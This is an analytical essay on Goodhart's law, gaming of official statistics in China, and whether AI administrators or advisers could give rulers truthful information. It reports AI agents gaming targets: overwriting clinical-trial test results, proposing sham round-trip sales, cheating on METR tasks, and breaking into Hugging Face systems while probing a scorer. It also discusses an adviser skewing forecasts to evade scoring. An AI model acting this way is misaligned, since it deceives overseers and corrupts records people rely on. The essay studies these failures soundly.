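In a 1975 work on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The familiar wording, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) attributes it to Keith Hoskin and credits Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

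David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant have since separated four mechanisms behind the law, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises them. The regressional kind occurs because a measure never matches the goal perfectly. The district with the best reported harvest probably owes part of its lead to generous weighing, and a ruler who knows this can discount its figure slightly. The extremal kind occurs when a relationship that holds in ordinary years fails at extreme values. Deliveries to the state granary usually rise with the harvest, but a district that suddenly delivers twice as much as ever may be sending in its seed grain. The causal kind occurs when the measure and the goal are correlated, but changing the measure doesn't change the goal. Rich districts own more tractors, but sending tractors to a district with poor soil may not make it rich. The adversarial kind occurs when somebody games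 the measure, perhaps by putting stones in the grain sacks to add weight.

Gaming a measure can be merely useless or harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls the law weak when pushing a measure too far does nothing for the true goal, and strong when it makes the true goal worse. The paper proves that which of these happens depends on how often the measure is wildly wrong. Suppose that a thousand districts have real harvests of between 80 and 120 tonnes. If every report is within 2 tonnes of the truth, the ten districts with the highest reports will be very good ones. But if ten reports are 200 tonnes too high, those ten districts will rank highest whatever their real harvests, and a ruler who orders the rest of the country to copy them will have picked them because of their reporting errors.

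### Ten units of effort

Suppose an administrator has 10 units of effort to spend on a district. Each unit spent on farming, such as repairing ditches, adds 2 tonnes to both the real and the measured harvest. Each unit spent on inflating the measurement, such as counting sacks twice, adds 5 tonnes to the measured harvest only. An administrator that maximises the measured harvest will therefore spend all 10 units on inflating it and report a gain of 50 tonnes, although the real harvest has not grown. Spending those units on farming would have raised both harvests by 20 tonnes.

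The ruler can send auditors. If they find and cancel a share *q* of the false gains, a unit of effort spent on the measurement adds only 5 × (1 − *q*) tonnes to the score. Farming is the better choice only if

*5 × (1 − q) < 2, which means q > 0.6*

Auditors who find half of the false grain therefore don't change what the administrator does. It still spends all its effort on the measurement, and the ruler sees a gain of 25 tonnes instead of 50. Auditors who find 59 per cent may even make things worse, because they replace an absurd figure with an equally false but plausible one. The administrator still does no farming, but the reported gain is now 20.5 tonnes, almost exactly what an honest administrator would report.

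He can lower the threshold by punishing false reports as well as cancelling them. If he subtracts one extra tonne for every false tonne his auditors find, farming becomes the better choice once they find 30 per cent of false tonnes. This would be easy with an AI administrator, since the penalty is just a lower score in training. But the penalty applies only to gaming that auditors catch, so training may also favour gaming they miss.

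The example is simplified. The first few false tonnes are usually the easiest to add, so a real administrator would probably report a mix of real and false gains. The ruler also may not know any of these numbers, including the share of false gains his auditors find.

### Machines that measure the air

China's air-pollution monitors are a good test of whether automatic readings can replace officials' figures. Since 2005 the central government has judged city leaders partly on environmental targets, and for years the cities reported their own air quality. The government then built a national network of almost 1,500 automatic stations.

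*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reported pollution just before and just after monitoring became automatic. Across 654 comparisons, reported PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) rose immediately by 35 per cent and stayed higher. The switch happened on different days in different cities, and there was no reason to expect a jump in real pollution on those days, so the old figures were almost certainly too low. If the automatic readings were correct, the earlier reports had left out about a quarter of the PM10. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose after automation, which suggests that residents had been relying on the false figures too.

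Local officials could no longer falsify the recorded pollution figures, so some of them manipulated the air around the sensors. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a working paper by Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), reports that officials commonly sprayed water near the stations. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. When the readings became suspiciously low, they sometimes took the stuffing out and put it back once pollution rose.

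The environment ministry responded by taking the stations away from the cities and, from 2016, having six private firms run them. Each firm covered cities scattered across several provinces, and the ministry paid the firms' costs so that they would not depend on local governments. But the cities could still give the firms other work. Fisman and his co-authors found that a city became 16.6 percentage points more likely to sign an environmental contract in a given quarter with the firm that ran its monitors, compared with the other five firms. Before the reform, the average chance of any such contract was 12.5 per cent. The increase came from cities whose leaders were 57 or younger and could still hope for promotion. There was no such change in cities whose leaders were older and too close to retirement.

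After a city signed one of these contracts, its stations reported cleaner air, while satellite measurements showed no change. Fisman and his co-authors estimate that the collusion cancelled 65 to 130 per cent of the improvement the reform had brought in those cities. It also led the cities to take action against fewer polluting firms within 15 kilometres of a station and against more of the firms farther away, which tended to be smaller and cleaner.

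The collusion is an inference, because nobody observed a firm altering a reading and the cities that signed such contracts had dirtier air to begin with. The inference is fairly strong, though, since it's hard to see why else ground station and satellite readings would begin to diverge just after a contract was signed.

Automation therefore made the pollution data more accurate, at least at first, because it removed the people who entered the figures. It began to fail when officials found another way to influence the readings. The satellites gave cruder estimates than the stations, but no mayor could interfere with them. Fisman and his co-authors rejected a more detailed pollution dataset because machine-learning software had built it partly from the ground stations' reports. An AI administrator that combined every available source could give the ruler a more detailed map of pollution with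 the tampered readings mixed in.

### The disease reports that Wuhan didn't send

The pollution monitors at least produced readings that someone could dispute, but a reporting system can also fail because nobody enters the facts. After the SARS epidemic of 2002–03, which officials had at first concealed, China built a computer network for reporting infectious diseases. It cost 730 million yuan, according to Yang Gonghuan, a former deputy director of the national Center for Disease Control, quoted in South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus*. A hospital could enter a patient's details and alert Beijing at once. *Centralization vs. Decentralization in COVID-19 Responses*, by Lv, Luo and Duckett, describes this centralised reporting as an attempt to overcome problems that SARS had revealed. In March 2019 the centre's director, Gao Fu, said he was "very confident" that nothing like SARS would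 happen again.

In December 2019, doctors in Wuhan began to see clusters of patients with unexplained pneumonia. Hospitals should have reported them through the network automatically, but according to a report carried by the NZ Herald, they deferred to local health officials, who withheld cases because they were reluctant to pass on bad news. Yang said she was surprised to learn that nobody used the network that month.

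Provincial officials gave a different account. According to the political science site Good Authority, they said that local disease-control centres had promptly told the national centre at the end of December, and they gave an award to Zhang Jixian, a doctor whose hospital had reported cases. Both accounts could be partly true. But if local offices passed on the news, they were doing what the network was supposed to make unnecessary.

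There were other obstacles besides local politics. Yang said the system had worked well in smaller outbreaks of avian flu and plague. Those diseases were already known, but this time somebody had to decide that a few odd cases of pneumonia were worth reporting. Once the epidemic grew, hospitals had hundreds of patients a day and little time for complicated forms.

An AI administrator that could read hospital records directly might have done better, because it could have noticed similar lung scans in several hospitals without waiting for anyone to fill in a form. This is probably the strongest case for using such a system. But it would still have depended on doctors writing down what they saw. After the police reprimanded Li Wenliang for warning his colleagues, a cautious doctor might have used milder words in patients' files too.

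### Red codes and poverty lists

In Henan province, officials went further and entered false data into a system themselves. During the pandemic, Chinese residents carried a health code on their phones, and a red code could stop them from travelling or leaving home. In 2022 several rural banks in Henan froze their customers' deposits, and when customers tried to travel to the provincial capital to protest, their codes turned red. Anastasopoulos and Lian treat the case as the clearest example of officials using the codes for political purposes. City investigators later found that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, and five people were disciplined.

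An AI administrator that used the codes to track infections would have seen an outbreak only among the customers of a few banks. It might have flagged this as strange, but it could not have learned the reason from the health data. The trick became public because the depositors noticed what they had in common and complained.

Officials can also push the same measure in opposite directions depending on the target. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that local authorities may hide incidents if leaders demand stability and exaggerate threats if leaders demand vigilance. A difference between two provinces' figures could therefore reflect different instructions rather than different conditions. Companies that sell surveillance systems to the government also have reason to overstate the systems' reliability.

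A target can distort the result even when every record is accurate. In its campaign to end extreme poverty by the end of 2020, China moved about 9.6 million poor people, many of them from remote mountain villages, to new housing. A family that moved from a crumbling mud house to a flat was better housed. But some families ended up far from their fields with few jobs nearby, and building a flat before a deadline is quicker than creating a lasting job. An official could truthfully report that a family met the housing standard even as that family became less able to support itself.

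It is unclear how many families lost out in this way, and many probably gained. But an AI administrator told to reduce the number of households on the poverty register could make the same choice. It would compare the cost of moving a family with the cost of finding the family work where they lived, and choose whichever removed more names from the list. An audit for false entries would find nothing wrong, because the fault would lie in the choice of target.

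Jeremy Wallace's history of Chinese government statistics describes how the country's leaders reacted after a few economic targets had hidden too much. Wallace writes that one response under Xi Jinping has been to try to quantify everything. For example, factories now have live monitoring of their filters, and cities have dozens of sensors for airborne particles. More measures make it harder to keep a false story consistent, but they also give officials more figures to manage, and the targets still leave out whatever nobody thought to measure.

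### When forgery becomes cheap

Many governments try to check officials' claims by asking for evidence. A village official who says he has inspected forty wells may have to upload a photograph of each one. Before image generators, he could reuse old photographs or photograph the same well forty times, but a careful reviewer might notice. Now he can generate photographs of forty different wells and have a language model write forty inspection reports, each listing different small defects.

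In the earlier example, a unit of effort spent on the measurement added 5 tonnes to the reported harvest. If it adds *m* tonnes instead, farming is the better choice only when

*q > 1 − 2/m*

Suppose AI makes forgery four times as productive, so that *m* rises from 5 to 20. The auditors then have to cancel more than 90 per cent of the false gains to make farming worthwhile, up from 60 per cent.

Auditors can use AI too. Software can compare thousands of photographs for repeated backgrounds and check whether the shadows fit the stated time of day. The system in Hefei that found shared typing errors in rival bids did something similar with text. It's hard to say whether auditors or forgers gain more, because any count of forged reports includes only the ones that somebody caught. A ruler could avoid part of this contest by using a meter in the well instead of relying on evidence from officials,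 but the meter would probably need guarding against tampering, as the pollution monitors did.

### AI agents with a target to meet

An AI administrator could also game the figure without help from officials, a behavior known as reward hacking. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left deliberate manipulation out of its predictions because the language models it studied were not powerful enough for it. The paper warned that later systems might be powerful enough, and some clearly are.

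In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models jobs with a performance target and rules that made the target harder to meet. In one of the 40 scenarios, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial. Only 30 qualified, and another 25 had test results just above the limit. One model decided without evidence that these 25 results were probably typing errors and replaced them with lower ones.

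The share of runs in which a model knowingly broke the rules ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 per cent for Grok 4.20, and was 21.2 per cent for GPT-5.5. When the instructions only mentioned the desired result, Grok 4.20 still broke the rules in 56.4 per cent of runs, and GPT-5.5 did so slightly more often than when it was directly ordered to reach the target. Models often judged their own conduct unethical when they reviewed it afterwards. Newer models broke the rules less often than older ones in five product families and more often in four.

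Li and colleagues warn against treating these figures as estimates of how often agents misbehave in real use. They designed the scenarios to put the target and the rules in conflict, and other AI models judged the results. Claude's clean record suggests that a capable agent need not cheat, although with only 40 scenarios its true rate of cheating could be several per cent.

The clinical trial would also worry a ruler because the agent overwrote the test results themselves. When an official exaggerates the harvest, an inspector can still visit the fields. But if nobody kept a copy of the original test results, a later auditor would find 55 eligible patients and conclude that the agent had done well.

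Agents can also help one another cheat. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), six AI agents ran competing firms in a simulated coffee trade for 90 days. When the researchers gave two rival roasters a revenue target, GPT-6 Astra proposed that the rivals sell goods back and forth at inflated prices. If one firm sells beans for $10,000 and buys them back for the same price, both firms can record $10,000 in revenue though neither has earned anything.

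Whether the scheme went ahead depended on the model running the other firm. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every time, while other models often accepted. The researchers' usual measure, profit, was harder to game than revenue because, when valuing leftover stock, it ignored trades between firms that sold to each other. A ruler whose grain and transport ministries each had a target for tonnes handled might want a different model to run each ministry, but counting each tonne only once would work better.

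### A test that the model games

Gaming can also prevent a ruler from learning how good his AI administrators are. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, records how long software tasks take skilled people and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same way.

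The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating. If it counted cheating as failure, as it usually does, it estimated that the model could handle tasks of about 11 hours. If it counted cheating as success, the estimate rose to more than 270 hours. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust. Based on other evidence, it thought the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

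A ruler would face the same difficulty if his AI administrator sometimes improved the harvest and sometimes only the reported figure. If he discovered the cheating, he would know that the reported harvest was too high, but not how large the real one was. He also wouldn't know whether the administrator couldn't farm, or could farm well but cheated because it was quicker.

METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It added that it might worry more if future models seemed to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to hide it. (OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change any of its conclusions.) Similarly, if a ruler punishes every false report he finds and then finds fewer, his officials may be lying less or hiding it better.

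In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly interested in finding out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many of them had by mistake received tasks that nobody could complete as intended, so the episode is a warning particularly about impossible targets, such as those China's communes had in 1958.

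### Checking the harvest another way

But a ruler doesn't have to trust the score. He can measure the result in a way the administrator can't influence, as the satellites did for China's air. He could send people to weigh the grain in a few randomly chosen villages, or compare the reported harvest with how much bread people buy.

This is a good reply for anything an inspector can weigh or count. Suppose AI administrators run a thousand districts and each reports a false gain of 50 tonnes. The ruler's inspectors visit 50 districts, chosen at random after the reports are in, and find no gain in any of them. The ruler has learned that the national figure is worthless by checking only one district in twenty.

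The same visits would do much less to stop the cheating. They cancel only 5 per cent of the false gains, far below the 60 per cent that would make farming worthwhile. To change the administrators' behaviour with so few visits, the ruler would have to subtract more than 11 extra tonnes for every false tonne found. A ruler who believes the inspectors can therefore learn the truth from a few visits while his government continues to produce false figures.

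AI administrators have one advantage over officials here. A ruler has no way to keep district officials out of their own granaries, but an engineer can let an AI system manage a district without letting it edit the records that auditors use, and can keep copies of every original entry. These precautions would have preserved the patients' test results in the clinical trial. They work only if the restrictions hold, and the agents in the July incident were supposed to be isolated from one another.

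The inspectors also have to remain independent, which is difficult if the people they inspect can reward them. Some of China's private monitoring firms seem to have lost their independence within three years, although the ministry had designed their contracts to protect it. Rotating inspectors between districts and banning them from doing other business where they inspect would help. The government did not impose such a ban, and Fisman and his co-authors suggest this may be because firms might then not have bid for the monitoring contracts.

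Some results can't be measured independently. No inspector can measure loyalty, and people who hide their opinions from one pollster will hide them from a second. Other results are known too late. The ruler may learn from death records that his grain policy failed, but only after people have starved.

Even an independent measure can lose its value once the ruler rewards people for it. Li Keqiang judged an economy by its electricity use, which worked partly because few officials thought of electricity as a target. But in 2012, executives in China's power industry told the *New York Times* that local officials were pressing power stations to hide a fall in electricity use.

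## Whether a ruler would want and trust an honest AI adviser

Accurate measurements and an honest adviser don't help a ruler who doesn't believe them. He may not want to question a belief he holds, or he may want the truth but suspect whoever brings it. His willingness to hear the truth is therefore separate from the information problem.

### Stalin and the German attack

On 16 June 1941 Moscow received a message from its intelligence station in Berlin that Hitler would attack the Soviet Union on 22 June. The source worked in the German Air Ministry. Fitin, the head of Soviet foreign intelligence, wrote in a 1970 memoir, translated as *Soviet Intelligence in World War II* (2015), that Stalin summoned him and his minister to the Kremlin and asked what kind of man had supplied the report. Fitin vouched for him. Stalin answered "Disinformation!" and sent them away. They telegraphed Berlin to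 have the message checked, but the Germans invaded before a reply arrived.

Fitin wrote for an anniversary of his own service, so he had reason to make it look good, but other evidence supports him. Steury (2006), reviewing *What Stalin Knew* by the former CIA officer David Murphy, mentions one tally of 87 separate, credible warnings in 1940 and 1941. He concludes that Stalin's intelligence services served him well and that Stalin alone was responsible for ignoring the warnings.

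Fear distorted some of the reports Stalin received. Ivan Proskurov, who ran military intelligence until 1940, insisted on telling Stalin the truth, and a firing squad shot him in October 1941. His successor, Filipp Golikov, suppressed or altered reports that contradicted Stalin's views, and prospered. Golikov admitted in 1965 that he had done this out of fear, according to *Response to Geoffrey Roberts, Stalin, Trump, and the Politics of Narcissism* (Bar-Joseph 2018). Stalin therefore had an information problem too, but better reporting would mostly have given him more warnings like the ones he was already rejecting.

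Historians disagree about why he rejected them. Geoffrey Roberts argues that Stalin had political reasons to avoid provoking Germany, that the evidence was ambiguous and that other Soviet leaders made the same mistake. Bar-Joseph replies that Marshal Timoshenko and General Zhukov also wanted to postpone the war, but thought it highly likely and asked for precautions from May onward. Bar-Joseph blames Stalin's paranoia and strong need for certainty.

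The evidence was less clear at the time than it looks now. Holloway, in *Stalin and Intelligence*, allows for inconsistencies in what reached Stalin, and *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion* cites Soviet military intelligence documents that dismissed some warnings as a British attempt to draw the country into war. The Germans also ran a deception campaign, which may have included two letters from Hitler assuring Stalin that he was moving troops east to protect them from British bombers. Some historians may doubt that the letters are genuine. This could explain why Stalin hesitated in the spring. It explains less well why he still forbade his forces to shoot down German reconnaissance planes in June, when close to four million enemy soldiers were gathering on the border.

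Suspicion of this kind can leave a ruler unconvinced by any number of reports. Suppose he thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of an attack. He believes a certain warning would appear 90 per cent of the time if an attack were coming, but that foreign spies would plant the same warning 80 per cent of the time if none were. One warning then raises his estimate only to 22 per cent. If he treated 87 such warnings as independent, they would raise it to odds of about 7,000 to 1 in favour of an attack. But if he thinks a single plot lies behind them all, they count as one warning and his estimate stays at 22 per cent.

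A ruler could dismiss an AI adviser more easily than Stalin could dismiss his spies, because distrust of the system would give him a reason to reject everything it told him. If a foreign company had built it, he could call its warnings foreign disinformation, and occasionally that might be true.

Some rulers would also make the same decision even if they believed an honest report. Hitler had poor intelligence about the Soviet Union, and in 1942 he told the Finnish commander, Marshal Mannerheim, that he had not known how many tanks it had. He added that knowing would have made the decision harder, but that he would have invaded anyway. He may have said this to avoid admitting to an ally that he had blundered into the war.

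### How autocrats have tried to learn the truth

Most rulers are less stubborn than this, and many have gone to great trouble to find out what is happening in their countries. The political scientist Martin Dimitrov spent 15 years researching how communist governments did it, mainly in Bulgaria and China. He relied mostly on documents that officials wrote for each other and never expected outsiders to read.

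Petitions were one of their best sources. Dimitrov told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2023) that citizens who ask for a flat or for unpaid wages don't lie about it, so complaints are free of preference falsification. Citizens may exaggerate, but a ruler who receives thousands of complaints about housing can be fairly sure there is a shortage. Complaints are also made in private, so unlike protests, they don't show other people that they are not alone.

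A fall in complaints could be a bad sign. CACR's interview *Martin K. Dimitrov on China's Regime Resilience in Comparative Perspective* (2023) describes a Bulgarian administrator who received very few complaints and said that either the government had solved everybody's problems or people no longer trusted it. In Eastern Europe, complaints declined as the regimes approached collapse. Xi Zhongxun, the father of China's present leader, also saw more complaints as a sign of more trust.

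Petitions have drawbacks for the ruler. People who ask for housing expect to get it, and become angrier if they don't. Very few petitions concern politics, so he learns more about problems such as housing repairs than about what people think of him. Officials also obstruct petitioners. China's central government used to rank local governments partly by how many petitioners travelled to Beijing, so some local officials sent men to intercept them on the way.

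A ruler can use secret opinion polls to ask the political questions directly, but frightened people don't answer them honestly. A former employee of Bulgaria's polling centre told Dimitrov that its internal surveys found 90 to 92 per cent agreement with official policy. The pollsters told the leaders that this couldn't be true, which the leaders already knew. Dimitrov found that such polls became more accurate in the 1980s as people grew less afraid. A ruler who depends on fear therefore gets reliable polls only as his hold on the population weakens. If a poll leaked, his opponents would also learn how numerous they are.

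A ruler can also have several agencies report on the same subject, so that each fears the others will expose its lies. But when the agencies disagree, he can believe the one he likes best. Stalin's agencies reached different conclusions about the German threat, and he favoured those that predicted a later war. Rival agencies can also spend their time plotting against each other or against the ruler.

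Controlled elections show a ruler where his support is weak and which local bosses can still bring out voters. He learns most if he lets people vote freely and counts honestly, but then he may lose. In June 1989 Poland's communists allowed competition for all the seats in the new upper house and about a third in the lower house. The opposition movement Solidarity won every seat it could in the lower house and 99 of the 100 in the upper. The party learned how unpopular it was, but so did the rest of the country, and by September Poland had a prime minister from Solidarity.

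A partly free press can investigate officials whom the ruler has no time to watch. *China's Strategic Censorship* (Lorentzen 2014) models a government that allows investigative reporting on low-ranking officials and adjusts the amount according to social tension. When people are fairly content, an article about a corrupt mayor helps the government replace him. When discontent is widespread, the same article may show readers that their anger is common and help them organise. In 1994, China's state television launched *Focus*, which investigated local abuses under close party supervision. But provincial censors have their own reasons to suppress such stories, because a scandal can ruin the careers of the officials they work for.

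Elections and the press inform the public as well as the ruler, which is the dilemma Egorov and Sonin described. Petitions and secret polls mostly avoid this, but he learns less from them about what people think of him.

Dimitrov is more optimistic than most about what secret sources can achieve. He argues that Bulgaria's leaders had excellent information by the 1980s and saw the collapse of 1989 coming, but fell because they could not act on it. Economic growth was too low to buy people off, and because so many people were no longer afraid, the police would have had to repress the whole population instead of a few opponents.

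This is strong evidence that a dictatorship can learn about discontent without a free press. It is weaker evidence about individual rulers, because an accurate report in an archive doesn't prove that the ruler believed it. Dimitrov also studied single-party communist regimes, which last longer than other dictatorships and built up their information systems over decades, whereas a general who has just seized power has no comparable system.

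### The argument for telling only the ruler

An AI adviser seems to offer a way out of the dilemma. It could read every petition, police report and sales record in the country and tell the ruler what they show. If it had no ambitions of its own, it could keep those findings secret from everyone else. If this worked, the ruler would have the benefits of a free press without its danger to him.

The argument is most convincing for facts that people already record and the ruler can act on quietly. If pharmacies in one town suddenly sell five times as much fever medicine, the adviser could notice within a day, and the ruler could send doctors without needing to show anyone else the comparison.

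But much of what the press reveals isn't in any record until a journalist goes looking for it. People talk to journalists because they hope publication will force somebody to act. A private system gives them less reason to speak, since they can't tell whether anyone has read what they said. If the ruler learns from a thousand complaints that a governor is stealing but keeps him for political reasons, people in that province will conclude that complaining is useless, and the adviser will have fewer complaints to read the next year.

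To keep receiving complaints, a ruler has to act on them, and his actions can reveal what he has learned. If he sends grain trains to one province, people there will realise he knows about the shortage, and people in the next province may ask why they have received nothing. This would still reveal less than a newspaper report would, because people in each province see only the trains sent there.

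The adviser would also need people to explain what the records mean. Dimitrov argues that this is why China still relies heavily on human informants despite its cameras and social media monitoring. Automatically collected data often don't show whether someone intends to oppose the government, so the police ask people who know him. Better AI may reduce this need, but it would still face the authoritarian data problem.

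Some rulers may not want an adviser to tell them the truth, even in secret, because they want to be able to claim ignorance. When a policy fails, a ruler can tell his colleagues that local officials deceived him. He loses that excuse if his adviser keeps a record showing, for example, that it told him in March that people were starving and that he read the message. He could order the engineers to delete the record, but then they would know about it too.

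### What China requires of its models

No public record shows what any autocrat asks of a private AI adviser. The closest evidence is what governments require of the models their citizens use, and China has the most detailed rules.

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. They also require providers to make answers more accurate and reliable. These demands are compatible for a question about chemistry but conflict when someone asks how many people the army killed around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

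A technical standard from 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, sets tests for whether a model follows the rules. A developer must keep at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. It must also keep at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. The second set includes questions on China's political system, history and national heroes, so a developer can't pass by making the model avoid politics altogether. It has to teach the model which political questions to answer and how to answer them acceptably.

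CEPA, an American policy institute, published an early prediction that China's censorship rules would hold back its AI. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers have since built very capable models under those rules, so censorship doesn't seem to prevent a model from being good at mathematics or programming.

In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to models from China and elsewhere. DeepSeek's model refused 36 per cent of them, while OpenAI's and Meta's refused under 3 per cent. When the Chinese models did answer, their answers tended to be shorter and less accurate. One described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. A ruler who used the model, like anyone else, could not tell from such an answer whether it was withholding the truth or had never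 learned it.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. The centre may be biased because it works for a rival government, but Pan and Xu found a difference in the same direction. Developers have since replaced most of the models in both studies.

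These rules and tests show what China's leaders want the public to hear, which may differ from what they want to hear themselves. The interim measures don't apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a research institute could legally build an uncensored model for officials.

### One model for the public and another for the ruler

A ruler could take advantage of this by giving the public a censored model and keeping an uncensored one for himself. Communist governments have long done something similar with news. China's state news agency, Xinhua, writes internal bulletins for senior officials about subjects it doesn't cover in public.

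Removing censorship from a finished model appears fairly easy. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. Its experts identified about 300 censored topics, and the company trained the model on some 40,000 prompts about them. Perplexity reported that the new version answered freely and reasoned as well as the original.

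But Perplexity's experts could list the forbidden topics without risk. In a dictatorship, the list would probably be least complete on the ruler's own mistakes, because its writers would be afraid to mention them, just as an engineer would be afraid to include them in training against flattery. Stopping a model from refusing questions may also leave other effects of its training in place. The security company CrowdStrike found in 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 normally wrote seriously flawed code in 19 per cent of cases, but in 27 per cent when the request said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an accidental effect of the model's political training. An engineer looking for censored answers would be unlikely to test for it.

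The public model would also influence what the private one reads. Suppose the district official with the bad harvest uses the public model to draft his report. He types that a third of the crop has failed, and the model writes that the district "faced some challenges but made steady progress". The ruler's uncensored model then receives a report that a censored model has softened. The ruler could give his officials the uncensored model too, but with hundreds of thousands of users it would no longer be private.

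A model is also a file, and one disloyal engineer could copy it. The copy might do less damage at first than the ruler fears. Egorov and Sonin describe a field experiment by Chen and Yang in which people in China received access to the uncensored internet. Few sought political information on their own, but those who acquired it changed their beliefs and even their intentions. A leaked model might matter most in a crisis, when many more people would want to know what the ruler knew.

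Econlib (2019) considers an older version of the same idea, in which an autocrat reads a free press while persuading his supporters that it prints lies. It argues that the arrangement would not last, because the public would gradually learn the truth from the press and the autocrat's entourage would keep telling him that the press was conspiring against him. The public would have less chance to learn from a private model than from newspapers, but the entourage would behave much as before. If the model indicated that a minister was stealing, the minister would say that hackers had corrupted it, and the ruler might have no way to tell whether this was true.

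Telling a ruler the truth in private may not be enough. Xinhua's bulletins existed throughout the Great Leap Forward and did not prevent the famine. Their writers were at a disadvantage compared with a model, because they worked for the state and had careers to protect. But some accurate reports of hunger reached Mao in 1959, and he still purged the minister who criticised his policy.

### Scoring the adviser's forecasts

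Stalin asked what kind of man had sent the report from Berlin. A ruler with an AI adviser can do better by checking how often its earlier forecasts were right. He can do this without understanding how the system works or trusting its engineers, provided that he makes it give its forecasts as numbers.

The usual way to score such forecasts is the squared-error rule, or Brier score, which gives each forecast a penalty, so lower totals are better. If the adviser gave the event a chance of *p*, its penalty is (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't.

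Suppose the true chance of winning a war is 0.3. An adviser that says 0.3 pays 0.49 if the ruler wins and 0.09 if he loses. Its expected penalty is

*0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21*

If it says 0.5 to please him, the expected penalty is 0.25. If it repeats his own estimate of 0.8, it is 0.46. In general, when the true chance is *q*, the expected penalty is

*q(1 − q) + (p − q)²*

The first part is the uncertainty of the event itself, which the adviser's answer cannot change. The second part is the added penalty for departing from the truth, and it is zero only when *p* equals *q*. An adviser therefore minimizes its expected penalty by reporting exactly what it believes.

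Not every reasonable-looking rule has this property. Suppose the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of the squared difference. An adviser that believed the chance of victory was 0.3 would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.3 but only 0.3 for reporting 0, so it would learn to forecast certain defeat.

The ruler could ask for hundreds of small forecasts a month, on bread prices, late trains or votes in foreign parliaments, and have them scored against what happened. Engineers could also train the adviser on these scores instead of on what his appointees like to hear. Accurate forecasts wouldn't prove that the adviser was honest about everything, because it could predict bread prices well and still flatter him about his popularity. But they would give him a record that his ministers and their rivals couldn't easily explain away.

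Someone still has to record what happened before a forecast can be scored. If officials report every year that the harvest met its target, an adviser that gives the target a 30 per cent chance of being met gets a penalty of 0.49 each time, while one that says 100 per cent gets none. The score would then reward the adviser for predicting the officials' lies. The ruler can avoid this only by scoring forecasts of things his officials can't misreport, such as prices on a foreign exchange or whether a bridge is still standing.

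### Wars and policies that leave no score

A ruler rarely makes his most important decisions, so he has few chances to score an adviser's forecasts about them. Suppose he has a 30 per cent chance of winning each war he considers, and an honest adviser tells him so while a flatterer says 50 per cent. After one war, the flatterer has a 30 per cent chance of having the better score, because the ruler may win. After ten wars, the flatterer would still be ahead about 15 per cent of the time and tied about 20 per cent of the time. The ruler would need more than 80 wars to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. He could score them on smaller military events instead, such as whether a unit reaches a town by Friday, but an adviser that predicts those well may not be good at predicting whether a foreign nation will surrender.

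A ruler cannot score an adviser's forecast about a policy he never tries. If the adviser gives an invasion a 30 per cent chance of success and the ruler decides against it, nobody will find out whether the forecast was right, and his generals can always say that he would have won.

Scoring an adviser's forecasts only for the policies the ruler adopts can encourage dishonesty. Suppose the ruler will choose whichever of two plans has the better forecast. Plan A has a 50 per cent chance of success and plan B has a 30 per cent chance. If the adviser reports this honestly, the ruler chooses A and the adviser's expected penalty is 0.25. If it claims that A has only a 20 per cent chance, he chooses B and its expected penalty falls to 0.21. The lie about A does not affect the adviser's score because the ruler never tries A. An adviser trained only to achieve good scores could therefore steer him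 toward plans whose results are easy to predict, even if those plans are worse.

*Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (Yiling Chen and colleagues, 2011) showed that a decision-maker can remove this incentive if every option has some chance of being chosen and the scores of options less likely to be chosen count for more. A ruler could do this with fertiliser by assigning a few villages at random, but doing it with wars would mean deciding at random whether to invade, and occasionally ordering an invasion his adviser thought hopeless.

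Where there are no scores, a ruler has to judge the adviser's arguments, and he may find them convincing whether or not they are right. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (June 2026), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI beat champion debaters at changing people's minds and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and a largely overlapping team found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Heads of state may be harder to persuade than the people in these experiments, but a system that could convince a reluctant ruler of a true warning could probably convince him of a false one too.

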